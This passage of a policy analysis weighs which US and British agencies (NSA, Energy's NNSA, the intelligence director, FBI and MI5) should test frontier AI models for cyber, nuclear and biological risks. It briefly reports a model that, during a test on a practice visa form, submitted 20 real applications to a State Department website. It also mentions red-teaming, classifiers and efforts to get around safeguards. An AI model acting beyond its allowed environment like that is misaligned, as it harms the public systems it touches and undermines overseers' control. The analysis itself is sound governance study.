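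These events are better evidence about the White House than about the NSA. They took place before the framework existed, and the export controls came from the Commerce Department, which is also the civilian testing centre's parent department. Giving the tests to a civilian agency would therefore not have protected Anthropic. But after this episode, a developer deciding whether to "volunteer" a model has to consider how the government might respond to a refusal.

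### An attacker's interest in flaws

A more specific objection, which does not apply to the Commerce centre, is that the NSA may have a reason to keep secret the flaws that testing uncovers. Suppose a model under test finds a flaw in a widely used program that the program's maker does not know about. The tester can tell the maker, who can repair it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers that run the program. An agency that only defends networks has little reason to keep quiet, but the NSA has a hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, and its director also commands the military's cyber force.

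Capable AI models make it riskier to keep such a flaw secret. Once other people have the same model, or one nearly as good, they may well find the same flaw by using it to examine the same program. The NSA's advantage could therefore last only weeks, while hospitals and banks stayed exposed.

The order partly addresses this objection. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA by 2 July to check reported flaws and help distribute fixes. But it does not require the NSA to hand over what it finds while testing models. The benchmark may also use simulated networks with known weaknesses, in which case testing would reveal few new flaws. Outsiders cannot check any of this, so the objection is based on the agency's incentives, not a proven case.

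### Developers and foreign customers

Developers have other reasons to be wary of NSA testing. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that NSPM-11 directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the targets as companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A developer that lets the NSA test its model may therefore also be selling to the same government, which may punish it for setting conditions on use.

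The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they design and train their models. It also warns that storing these details in federal systems would give hostile actors a target. The NSA protects secrets better than most agencies, but hostile actors would have a strong incentive to steal a collection of information about every leading American model.

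The largest companies have taken part despite distrust. OpenAI participated in the first weeks and had already offered its most advanced models to vetted parts of government before the order. This is limited evidence of trust, since it came after the June export controls and OpenAI had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House.

Foreign customers' reactions are harder to judge. A European bank might worry that an American spy agency had access to the model for a month before the bank did and knew how to exploit it. Some buyers may turn to open-weight models or models made in their own countries, though there is little evidence yet on how many. Allied governments have more concrete reasons to worry after Britain's experience in September.

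### OpenAI's proposal for a civilian lead

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that evaluations should be mandatory and that the Commerce Department's civilian centre should run them. This would fix two weaknesses of the order, because every leading developer would have to take part and the tester would have no use for undisclosed flaws. Publishing the methods would also help reassure foreign buyers.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the proposal. It had worked with the centre since 2024 and knew what its tests involved. A large company can absorb the cost of evaluation more easily than a small rival, and a mandatory rule would bind competitors that had declined to volunteer. The government had also interfered with one of OpenAI's launches that same month, so predictable rules were worth money to the company. These interests are a reason to look closely at who would have to be tested and at what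 cost, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

The greater difficulty is that the centre had neither the money nor the stable leadership to run a mandatory national scheme that summer. Supporters can reply that a legal mandate might have brought both, but a lasting mandate would probably need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service lists draft bills that would require tests or set rules for them.

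On the evidence so far, the NSA should carry out the secret part of cyber testing. No civilian body could soon match its knowledge of real attacks, and some tests are useful only if they stay secret. The case for letting the NSA run the whole process is much weaker. Publishing rules, dealing with small developers and reporting to the public are ordinary civilian work, and the Commerce centre was doing some of it until officials intervened. Adding NIST to the list of those the NSA director must consult would require no new legislation and could happen immediately.

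### Outside assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a different remedy for the concentration of power in one director. The Defense Department would choose several federally funded research and development centres to assess models under the order. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 such centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

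Under the plan, a research centre would test the model and report to the cleared agencies, which would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to how the government approves cloud services, where outside assessors check a product before officials authorise it. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The research centres have secure facilities and staff who already work with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is weaker in this respect. Under it, each company partners with an external auditor or evaluator, but it does not specify what the auditor must test or name an agency to supervise the work, as National Law Review's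 *Trump's AI Accord* explains. The accord does, however, cover biological and chemical threats, which the NSA's benchmark omits.

The critics want assessors to be independent of political pressure as well as of developers. Staff at a research centre sponsored mainly by the Defense Department would find it awkward to tell the NSA, which is part of the same department, that its benchmark was poor. They could usefully catch technical errors, but they would be badly placed to resist political pressure. The Federation's separate proposal for a national AI laboratory under the Commerce Department would avoid that tie, but it would require building a new institution.

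The other problem is that an extra assessor would use up some of the government's time, which is 30 days at most. The Federation accepts this loss of time and thinks it manageable, because the candidates already hold defence contracts. Even less time would be lost if the assessor tested the model alongside the NSA instead of waiting for its results. The assessor's report would probably be classified, so the public would gain little from it unless the agreement required an unclassified summary.

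## Weapons laboratories: the US Department of Energy

The NSA's secret benchmark covers only hacking. Most American nuclear weapons experts work for the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the nuclear stockpile and the three weapons laboratories. Since 2024 the NNSA has tested commercial AI models to see whether they could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Two senators want the department to test every advanced AI system for a much wider range of dangers.

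### Why even the questions may be secret

A tester may want to know whether a model can help with a step in weapon design that textbooks leave out. The tester must know that the step exists and is difficult in order to write the question, and must know the correct answer in order to mark the model's response. If those facts are classified, only people with the right clearance can do either job.

A list of such questions would show a reader which problems weapon designers consider hard. The marks would reveal even more, because a model can produce many plausible answers and a mark shows which one is right. A company that received its own model's marked answers might therefore learn that one of the model's guesses was a weapons secret.

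Testers also need a safe way to ask their questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an open research problem and suggests that either the company guarantees to delete the data or the model runs on government hardware in a secure facility. The second option protects the questions better, but the company must trust the government to protect its model.

The argument for secrecy has limits even for nuclear weapons. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a repost of a *WIRED* article, points out that the original nuclear science is 80 years old. A group that wanted a crude bomb would need fewer secrets than a state designing a modern warhead, and both would need enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. Testers without security clearance can check how well a model explains the published physics, but they may not recognise an answer that goes beyond it.

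### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. The model ran in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading commercial model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later models, and gave Anthropic feedback.

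The public has learned little about the results. In one of Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, the section on radiological and nuclear risks takes up less than a page, while the description of the biological tests takes up several. Outsiders cannot tell whether the nuclear tests produced few findings or findings that nobody is allowed to publish.

More is known about a second project, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on 21 August 2025. Anthropic and the NNSA had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to look for users who may be seeking help with nuclear weapons. The classifier does not measure how much help the model could give them.

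Anthropic describes how it and the NNSA built the classifier without exchanging their secrets. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, whose staff turned the list into a classifier. To keep users' conversations private, they tested it on artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

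The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed made up 3.8% of the whole test (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73).

That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on those 80. That error rate would matter a great deal in real use, because nearly all conversations are harmless. If 100,000 people asked about nuclear subjects and ten of them wanted a weapon, the classifier would probably catch nine or ten of the ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 innocent people.

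When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it produced false alarms, including some for people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged members of Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running. Because the red team used deliberately alarming prompts, while a spy would try to sound like a reactor engineer, this result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence.

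At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's page on the project still gave only these preliminary figures, with no detection rate for real use. The method of cooperation is probably more valuable than the scores, because the NNSA turned secret knowledge into a list that uncleared engineers could use, and Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers. But 16 months passed between the first tests and the announcement, and the list can only catch approaches that the NNSA thought of and was willing to reveal.

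### How far the argument carries to biology

Scientists publish most of what they know about pathogens, and most of the experts work in universities, hospitals and companies. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) warns against overestimating the need for security clearances. Much biological testing can use non-sensitive tasks, such as having a model explain a method or help someone find out why an experiment failed. Hong's laboratory trial took this approach.

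Outsiders can also alert officials to a danger. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a briefing in a White House office building. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, tell the story to show how far AI has lowered the barriers. The story is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Casagrande was already an expert and assembling the ingredients is a large part of the difficulty.

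Some biological knowledge is still secret, including intelligence on what other states have made and classified data on engineered pathogens. A test of whether a model could help a state improve a weapon might need both. Hersman and Nelson add that chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread between people each require different technical steps, so a test about pandemic viruses is of little use for assessing these other threats. They suspect that a lack of classified data is one reason why AI companies have retreated from some safety commitments, though they give no direct evidence. They want joint teams of government and company staff cleared to see both sides' information.

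Part of the work of assessing biological misuse therefore requires experts with security clearances, but they need not come from the Energy Department. The Commerce centre's TRAINS taskforce also includes defence and medical research agencies, and Britain's institute can call on Dstl.

### Who should write which test

Thurnherr and colleagues look at who should develop a test, which is a separate question from who should run it. A government institute can write the test itself, write it with contractors, or pay an independent group to write it. The AI company can also write its own. They first ask who is capable of the work, then who among those would be fast and independent enough. The table applies their eight criteria to three tests. The biological and cyber recommendations are theirs, but they give no nuclear example, so that column extends their reasoning.

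| Criterion | Nuclear: secret questions about weapon design | Biology: uplift trial with published knowledge | Cyber: attack tests without inside access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Very rare, mostly in weapons laboratories | Rare, mostly civilian | More common, in and out of government |
| Secret information | Essential | Little | Some |
| Urgency | Lower, as materials are hard to get | High | High |
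| Need for a developer that puts public safety first | Very high | Very high | High |
| Access to the model | Must run on secure computers | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
| Cost | High, because of security | Low to design, high to run in a laboratory | Low for simple tasks, high for realistic networks |
| Skill in testing AI | High | Moderate | High |
| Ease of checking the test | Only other cleared experts can | Other scientists can repeat it | Outsiders can repeat it if they have the tasks |
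| Who should write it | Weapons laboratories, with AI testers | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies |

The criteria have no fixed weights, so two officials could apply them and disagree. But secrecy can rule out a candidate at the first step. A university team without clearances cannot write the nuclear test, however excellent, cheap or independent it is.

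The answer also depends more on the test than on the field. Thurnherr and colleagues give a second biological example, in which testers with deep access to a model try to extract detailed instructions for advanced weapons. They assign this test to government because it could require classified information. The NSA's cyber benchmark belongs in government for the same reason. The British institute built its Zero Energy range with a private security company, which is closer to the joint development option that Thurnherr and colleagues describe.

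The nuclear test is the hardest to check, because the public has to trust people it cannot question. One weapons laboratory could at least review another's questions and scoring. Weapons scientists may also be poor at getting the best performance out of a model, and so underestimate the danger. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests combining officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the AI company in one team. For nuclear questions, the company's staff would need security clearances too.

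### Proposals to give Energy a larger role

On 29 September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those that refused could not release their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

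The programme would cover weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and serious damage to civil liberties and the labour market. Testers would try to get past safeguards as a sophisticated attacker would. The department would also have to arrange independent classified assessments where feasible. Within 360 days the energy secretary would recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

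The bill would require developers to have their systems tested, but it does not require the systems to pass. The department could not block a system merely because the results were alarming. The threshold could also miss a smaller model built specifically for biology, because the threshold is based on computing power rather than on what a model can do.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reports that the bill includes no new money. That is a serious gap for a programme that has to test every leading model within months. The *Review* also predicts that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would turn into active regulation. As of June 2026, the latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* was the bill's referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. That month, members of the House circulated a rival draft that would establish the Commerce centre in law and give it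 $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The White House has been less specific. On 30 July 2025 its science director, Michael Kratsios, said that the government needed the right experts in the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies to work out how to evaluate CBRN risks. In CSIS's transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he describes biologists questioning a model one prompt at a time and says that the national laboratories could supply such people. He wanted NIST to work on the science of measuring models, which made for a rough division of labour, but he did not announce a transfer of responsibility. Horizon notes that the executive order of June 2026 gave Energy no task, although NSPM-11 directed it to commission secure computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national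 security.

The Department of Energy is well suited to some of this work. It has 17 national laboratories, with scientists in every CBRN field and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on one of these supercomputers for national security research. Few other public bodies already have facilities where they could test a model against classified weapons data.

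The department's experience is narrower outside the nuclear field. In April 2026 it announced a testbed, built with Lawrence Livermore, where power companies can attack AI models to find weaknesses. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes tests for manipulation and leaked data. These tests help a company protect its own AI but do not show whether a model could help a terrorist.

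Speed is another concern. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that cautious spending and bureaucratic inertia can slow any government agency in a new field. In December 2025 the NNSA was still asking companies and universities how best to use AI in classified settings, with replies due by 23 January. This is weak evidence that Energy buys technology more slowly than other departments, but a programme with a 90-day deadline would not have time for many such rounds.

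The department also wants AI to succeed. It is central to the Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme to speed up science with AI, and Congress gave it $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry. The NNSA hopes AI will "accelerate nuclear weapons development timelines", according to FedScoop's *US nuclear security agency seeks information on AI for national security*. An official who reports a serious danger in a partner's model might therefore delay a colleague's project.

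Bringing developers and weapons laboratories together also creates a security risk. CSIS warns that a hacker seeking only a company's AI might appear to be spying on nuclear systems, which could provoke a much stronger response. The Senate bill would add to the risk by letting the Department of Energy collect the weights of every leading American model.

The Department of Energy should write and score the nuclear tests, because no other body has both the knowledge and the facilities. The case for moving the other tests there is weak, since much of the biology and cyber testing needs different experts and other agencies can already commission work from the national laboratories. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce centre's agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified environments. The centre could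 therefore keep its relationships with developers and hire cleared weapons scientists from the laboratories for questions that its own staff are not allowed to see.

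## Foreign intelligence: the US Director of National Intelligence

A weapons scientist can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, but finding out which foreign countries or groups are trying to build one is the job of foreign intelligence agencies. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates these agencies, oversees their main budget and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer who became a financial regulator and then a federal prosecutor, took the post on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

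### What foreign intelligence adds and what it lacks

Intelligence about other states matters most where a peaceful programme and a weapons programme look alike. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024) points out that the treaty banning biological weapons defines them by intent and function. Suppose two government laboratories use the same AI tool to predict how a virus might mutate, one to design vaccines and the other to defeat them. Testing the tool would give the same result in both cases, but an informant or an intercepted message might reveal each laboratory's purpose.

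Foreign models that nobody offers for testing pose a similar problem. The Commerce centre can download open-weight models from Chinese companies, but a foreign army has no reason to publish a model it has trained to attack power stations. An intelligence agency might learn that such a model exists, who uses it and for what, but it would seldom get a copy to test. Its estimate of the model's abilities would therefore be much rougher than the centre's estimates for open-weight models.

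Intelligence agencies also watch groups that plan attacks from abroad, and can find warning signs that would not appear in a test of a chatbot. Al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo all showed interest in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. LaLonde and colleagues suggest looking for leaders willing to cause mass casualties, recruits with scientific training, money and possibly help from a state. A group also has to try out its weapon before an attack, which gives agencies a chance to notice it.

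The director can do much less inside the United States. The FBI belongs to the intelligence community and can pass on what it learns about suspects there, but the director cannot open a criminal investigation or order an American company to hand over a model. Clayton told CNBC in October that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Most foreign intelligence agencies also have little experience testing advanced models, though the NSA is the main American exception.

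### The director's task under NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, a June 2026 national security memorandum, President Trump directed the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The task covers everything from chips to foreign governments' AI policies, wherever they threaten American security or competitiveness. Horizon describes the director as the lead for this work, but the White House text only sets a priority for agencies that already collect such information and creates no new body.

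That range is too wide to guarantee much attention to catastrophic misuse. The agencies could devote their reports to Chinese chip factories and never study whether a state uses AI to design pathogens. The task also has no deadline, although Trump set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for many other tasks in the same memorandum. The secretary of state, in consultation with the director, must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. This is useful because a small country could then receive warnings that it had no means of producing itself.

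The director also has a role in the NSA's partnerships with AI companies. Intelligence analysts could learn from these partnerships how developers test models.

The director and the NSA also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The requirement is in a section on adopting AI, so the methods are probably meant to check that the government's own systems work and are secure. Such methods would not measure how much a model helps a terrorist.

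### The MITRE study

The director's office had examined AI and biological weapons more than two years before NSPM-11. Its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center paid for a study that LaLonde and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, finished in February 2024. They set out to describe how AI and biotechnology were combining, judge how people might misuse the combination, and suggest warning signs for the government to monitor. The study covered how someone might make a biological agent, but not how they might spread it.

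LaLonde and colleagues first reviewed four kinds of AI tool: chatbots, and specialised programs that design proteins, plan how to make chemicals with enzymes, or predict how viruses mutate. They then wrote seven scenarios, each pairing an attacker with a goal. Four of them show how much the value of AI depends on who uses it:

| Attacker | Goal | Help from chatbots | Help from specialised tools |
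|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person with little money | Existing pathogen or toxin | Some, with finding and growing it | Probably too difficult to use |
| Disgruntled graduate student in biology | Pathogen made more dangerous | Little or none | Useful, but the student must still test the designs |
| Terrorist group | Existing pathogen or toxin | Some, with planning and failed experiments | Probably too difficult to use |
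| State | Pathogen made more dangerous | Little | Faster research, with fewer designs to test |

In the other three scenarios, states wanted a completely new agent, genetic changes to improve human performance, or a new toxin. AI was of little practical help with the genetic changes or the toxin.

LaLonde and colleagues concluded that AI shortens timelines and lowers barriers, but that it was "highly unlikely to provide dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor". In some circumstances, chatbots were no more useful than a web search. They were more worried about the protein and virus tools, though these required real expertise. MITRE's computational biologists spent up to 80 hours installing some of the protein-design tools, and the predicted success rate of such tools was only 20% to 50%.

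These conclusions are expert judgements about early 2024, and LaLonde and colleagues ran no trial to measure uplift. They recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year. Their view of chatbots is outdated, since the latest models score more than twice as high as experts on a written virology test. AI agents could probably also do much of the installation that took MITRE's staff 80 hours. Later evidence better supports their emphasis on practical skill. Hong's laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant uplift among novices.

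The study ends with nine warning signs. Seven concern technology, such as wider use of small DNA-making machines, chatbots that operate the specialised tools, and protein-design tools that are right more than 90% of the time. The other two are a state with dangerous biological materials becoming a leader in AI, and a state building an advanced biotechnology industry, which many peaceful countries hope to do.

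A scientific institute could follow most of these nine developments from public sources, and none of them is about intent. The centre may have covered intent in classified work, but the public study is better evidence that an intelligence office can hire scientific experts than that it can combine their expertise with secret intelligence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

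The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in managing them. If those days are counted from Trump's announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. But Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that they began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. *The Task Force Is Real* (White Rabbit Report, 2026), a blog post that relays Politico's reporting, also mentions an option to extend the deadline.

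The Force has no known testing staff. Financial Express reports that it will not work as a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. Other agencies still do the technical work. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the NSA, NIST and CISA published their practices on control incidents the day after the Force's first formal meeting.

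The Force gave even the study of risk to another body, asking the president's council of science advisers to examine cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. CNA reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first AI czar, will lead this study. The Force also created committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but none devoted to biological or chemical weapons.

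The Force's first case was an accident. While testing a model on a practice visa form, Anthropic found that the model had submitted 20 incomplete applications through the State Department's real website. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system. The system will also cover hacks and jailbreaks. Reports of these could help with threat assessment by showing how people get past safeguards and perhaps what they want.

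Companies may not have to use it. Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). But the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account given to Bloomberg (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

By early December 2026 the Force had not published a risk assessment. On 12 November its members discussed how infrastructure companies could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. AI companies later promised officials they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies also want an independent oversight committee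 to meet by 31 January 2027. Both steps could give an assessor useful information, but the companies would choose the auditors.

### Whether an intelligence chief should be in charge

Clayton can see secret reports from across the intelligence community and set priorities for what it collects. If a test showed that a model helped with a difficult step in making a toxin, he could make it a priority for the agencies to find out whether any foreign group had been trying to learn that step. A civilian institute could only request that they look. He also oversees the National Counterterrorism Center, whose analysts already combine secret reports about terrorism.

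Clayton's access to the president may help when agencies disagree. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the Cabinet factions that the Force must reconcile as "fiercely divided". Two weeks after his appointment, Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. Those reviews came too early to reflect results. Clayton chairs the Force, but the NSA director still designates covered frontier models.

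One objection is that an intelligence chief used to classified reports may also withhold test results that outside scientists could check. Another is that a foreign intelligence official may neglect threats at home.

Other bodies partly make up for this second weakness. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which includes the FBI and will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Giving intelligence agencies a larger role at home would put civil liberties at risk. The privacy group EPIC already complains that NSPM-11 gives civil liberties only "lip service" (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

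The most serious objection is that political leaders could distort the assessment. A director of national intelligence should be able to tell the president that a policy is failing, but Clayton now also helps run AI policy, and Trump has told the Force to ensure that America continues to lead in AI. Clayton rejected calls for a pause in AI development in a September television interview, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. An analyst who found evidence for a pause would therefore have to send it to a superior who had publicly opposed one.

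### The Iraq estimate of 2002

American intelligence agencies have seriously misjudged a weapons threat under political pressure before. In September 2002, as President George W. Bush's administration argued for confronting Iraq, senators asked for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons, which the agencies produced in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles of either kind of weapon and no active nuclear programme.

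Part of the nuclear argument rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else, and it was right. The classified estimate recorded the department's disagreement. The CIA's public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the Energy Department's experts.

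The judgement about biological weapons relied heavily on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. German intelligence would not let American officers interview him before the war, and his account of mobile weapons laboratories turned out to be false.

Two inquiries looked for political interference. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the evidence, but it found no sign that officials had pressured analysts to change them. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It called the agencies "dead wrong" and blamed mainly poor collection and analysis, though it also found that the political climate had discouraged scepticism. Neither inquiry was assigned to examine how policymakers used the intelligence,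 so their findings do not clear the administration of misusing it.

The case therefore only partly supports the fear of politicisation. Nobody needed to order a false conclusion, because analysts already believed that Iraq had weapons and knew that a war was likely. The pressure on AI assessments in 2026 would probably push the other way, since Bush's officials wanted evidence of a threat, whereas Trump has dismissed warnings about AI and wants rapid development. Analysts could understate the danger, and that mistake might be harder to discover because no invasion would follow to expose it.

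The Iraq case gives stronger support to the objection about secrecy. The public could not see which experts disagreed, and American analysts could not question Curveball, their most important source on biological weapons. Testing AI models partly avoids this problem because a second team can repeat a test on the same model, whereas nobody could check Curveball's story that way. Evidence about intent will still come from informants and intercepted messages that few people are allowed to examine.

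Congress created the director's post in December 2004, mainly because of the failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and partly because of the Iraq estimate. The law requires the director to provide objective intelligence, independent of political considerations. That duty is hard to combine with running the president's AI policy, so the director should supply the intelligence on foreign states and groups, and somebody else should chair the policy body. If Clayton keeps both jobs, he could at least let the testing agencies write the technical judgements in the February report and publish any disagreements under the names of the dissenting agencies.

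## Domestic security services: MI5 and the FBI

The FBI investigates Americans who plan attacks at home, which the Director of National Intelligence cannot do. MI5 has a similar job in Britain. Both usually start from a lead, such as a call from a worried relative, an informant's report, an intercepted message or a warning from another country. Officers check whether the lead is credible and whom it concerns, then look at what the person buys, where they travel and whom they meet. If the person seems dangerous, the service decides how urgent the case is and how far to intrude on their life. FBI agents can make arrests, but MI5 has to ask the police to make them.

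This way of working is well suited to judging intent, because investigators can compare what people say with what they do. Many people write online that they would like to poison a crowd, but very few go on to order laboratory equipment under a false name.

A domestic security service is much less suited to forecasting what the next AI model will allow. Its investigations start with someone who has already done something suspicious, and no outside plotter has used a model before its release. Even after release, the service learns mainly about the plotters it catches, who may be less careful than the others. MI5 has units that study how Britain's enemies might act over the next five years. But its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said in October 2026 that AI was shortening the period they could usefully look ahead, according to Sada Elbalad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, which relays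 a Politico report.

AI may also change which clues a plot leaves. McCallum explained in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address* that basic attacks need little preparation, so they give investigators fewer clues and less time to find them. A biological plot should leave more clues, since the plotter needs materials, equipment and usually advice. But a plotter who asks a chatbot for advice does not have to approach a chemist who might call the police, so the clue is in a company's records instead.

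### Mandates and legal thresholds

MI5's founding statute does not mention weapons of mass destruction, but MI5's duty to protect national security covers them. The British police site ProtectUK lists the spread of these weapons among the main threats to the country, alongside terrorism, espionage and cyber threats. MI5 publishes little about the teams that investigate such weapons. Its most visible work with technology is advice from its National Protective Security Authority, which helps organisations, including start-ups and universities, protect their buildings and vet their staff, according to MI5's *about us*.

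MI5's investigations must serve one of its legal functions, but British law sets no single level of suspicion for opening a case. The requirements are stricter for more intrusive methods. To intercept someone's messages, MI5 normally needs a minister to judge that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge to approve that decision.

The FBI set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006 to bring its work on these weapons together. It also placed a coordinator in each field office, who gets to know local laboratories, chemical suppliers and emergency services. A separate Cyber Division investigates hacking. Guidelines that the attorney general issued in 2008 set three levels of inquiry, shown here with an invented chatbot user:

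| Level | What agents need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | A legitimate purpose, such as checking a tip, but no particular evidence | A company reports strange questions about toxins |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a crime or security threat may exist | The user also wrote that he wanted to poison a crowd |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate one | He has also ordered the raw materials under a false name |

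Only a full investigation allows wiretaps and searches that require a warrant. Agents may not conduct an investigation at any level solely to monitor speech that the US constitution protects, which includes most questions a person might ask a chatbot.

All these rules concern people and suspected threats, and they give neither service a general right to examine an unreleased model.

### What their leaders have said

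In October 2023 the domestic security chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University. They spoke mostly about Chinese theft of advanced technology, including AI. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, also said that terrorists had used AI to spread propaganda and had tried to get around models' safeguards to learn about bomb-making.

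McCallum gave a fuller warning on 16 October 2025. He said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, according to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*, which drew on CNN's coverage. States were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He also raised the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which is misalignment rather than misuse. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun to work on that risk. McCallum gave no examples of AI making a suspect more dangerous.

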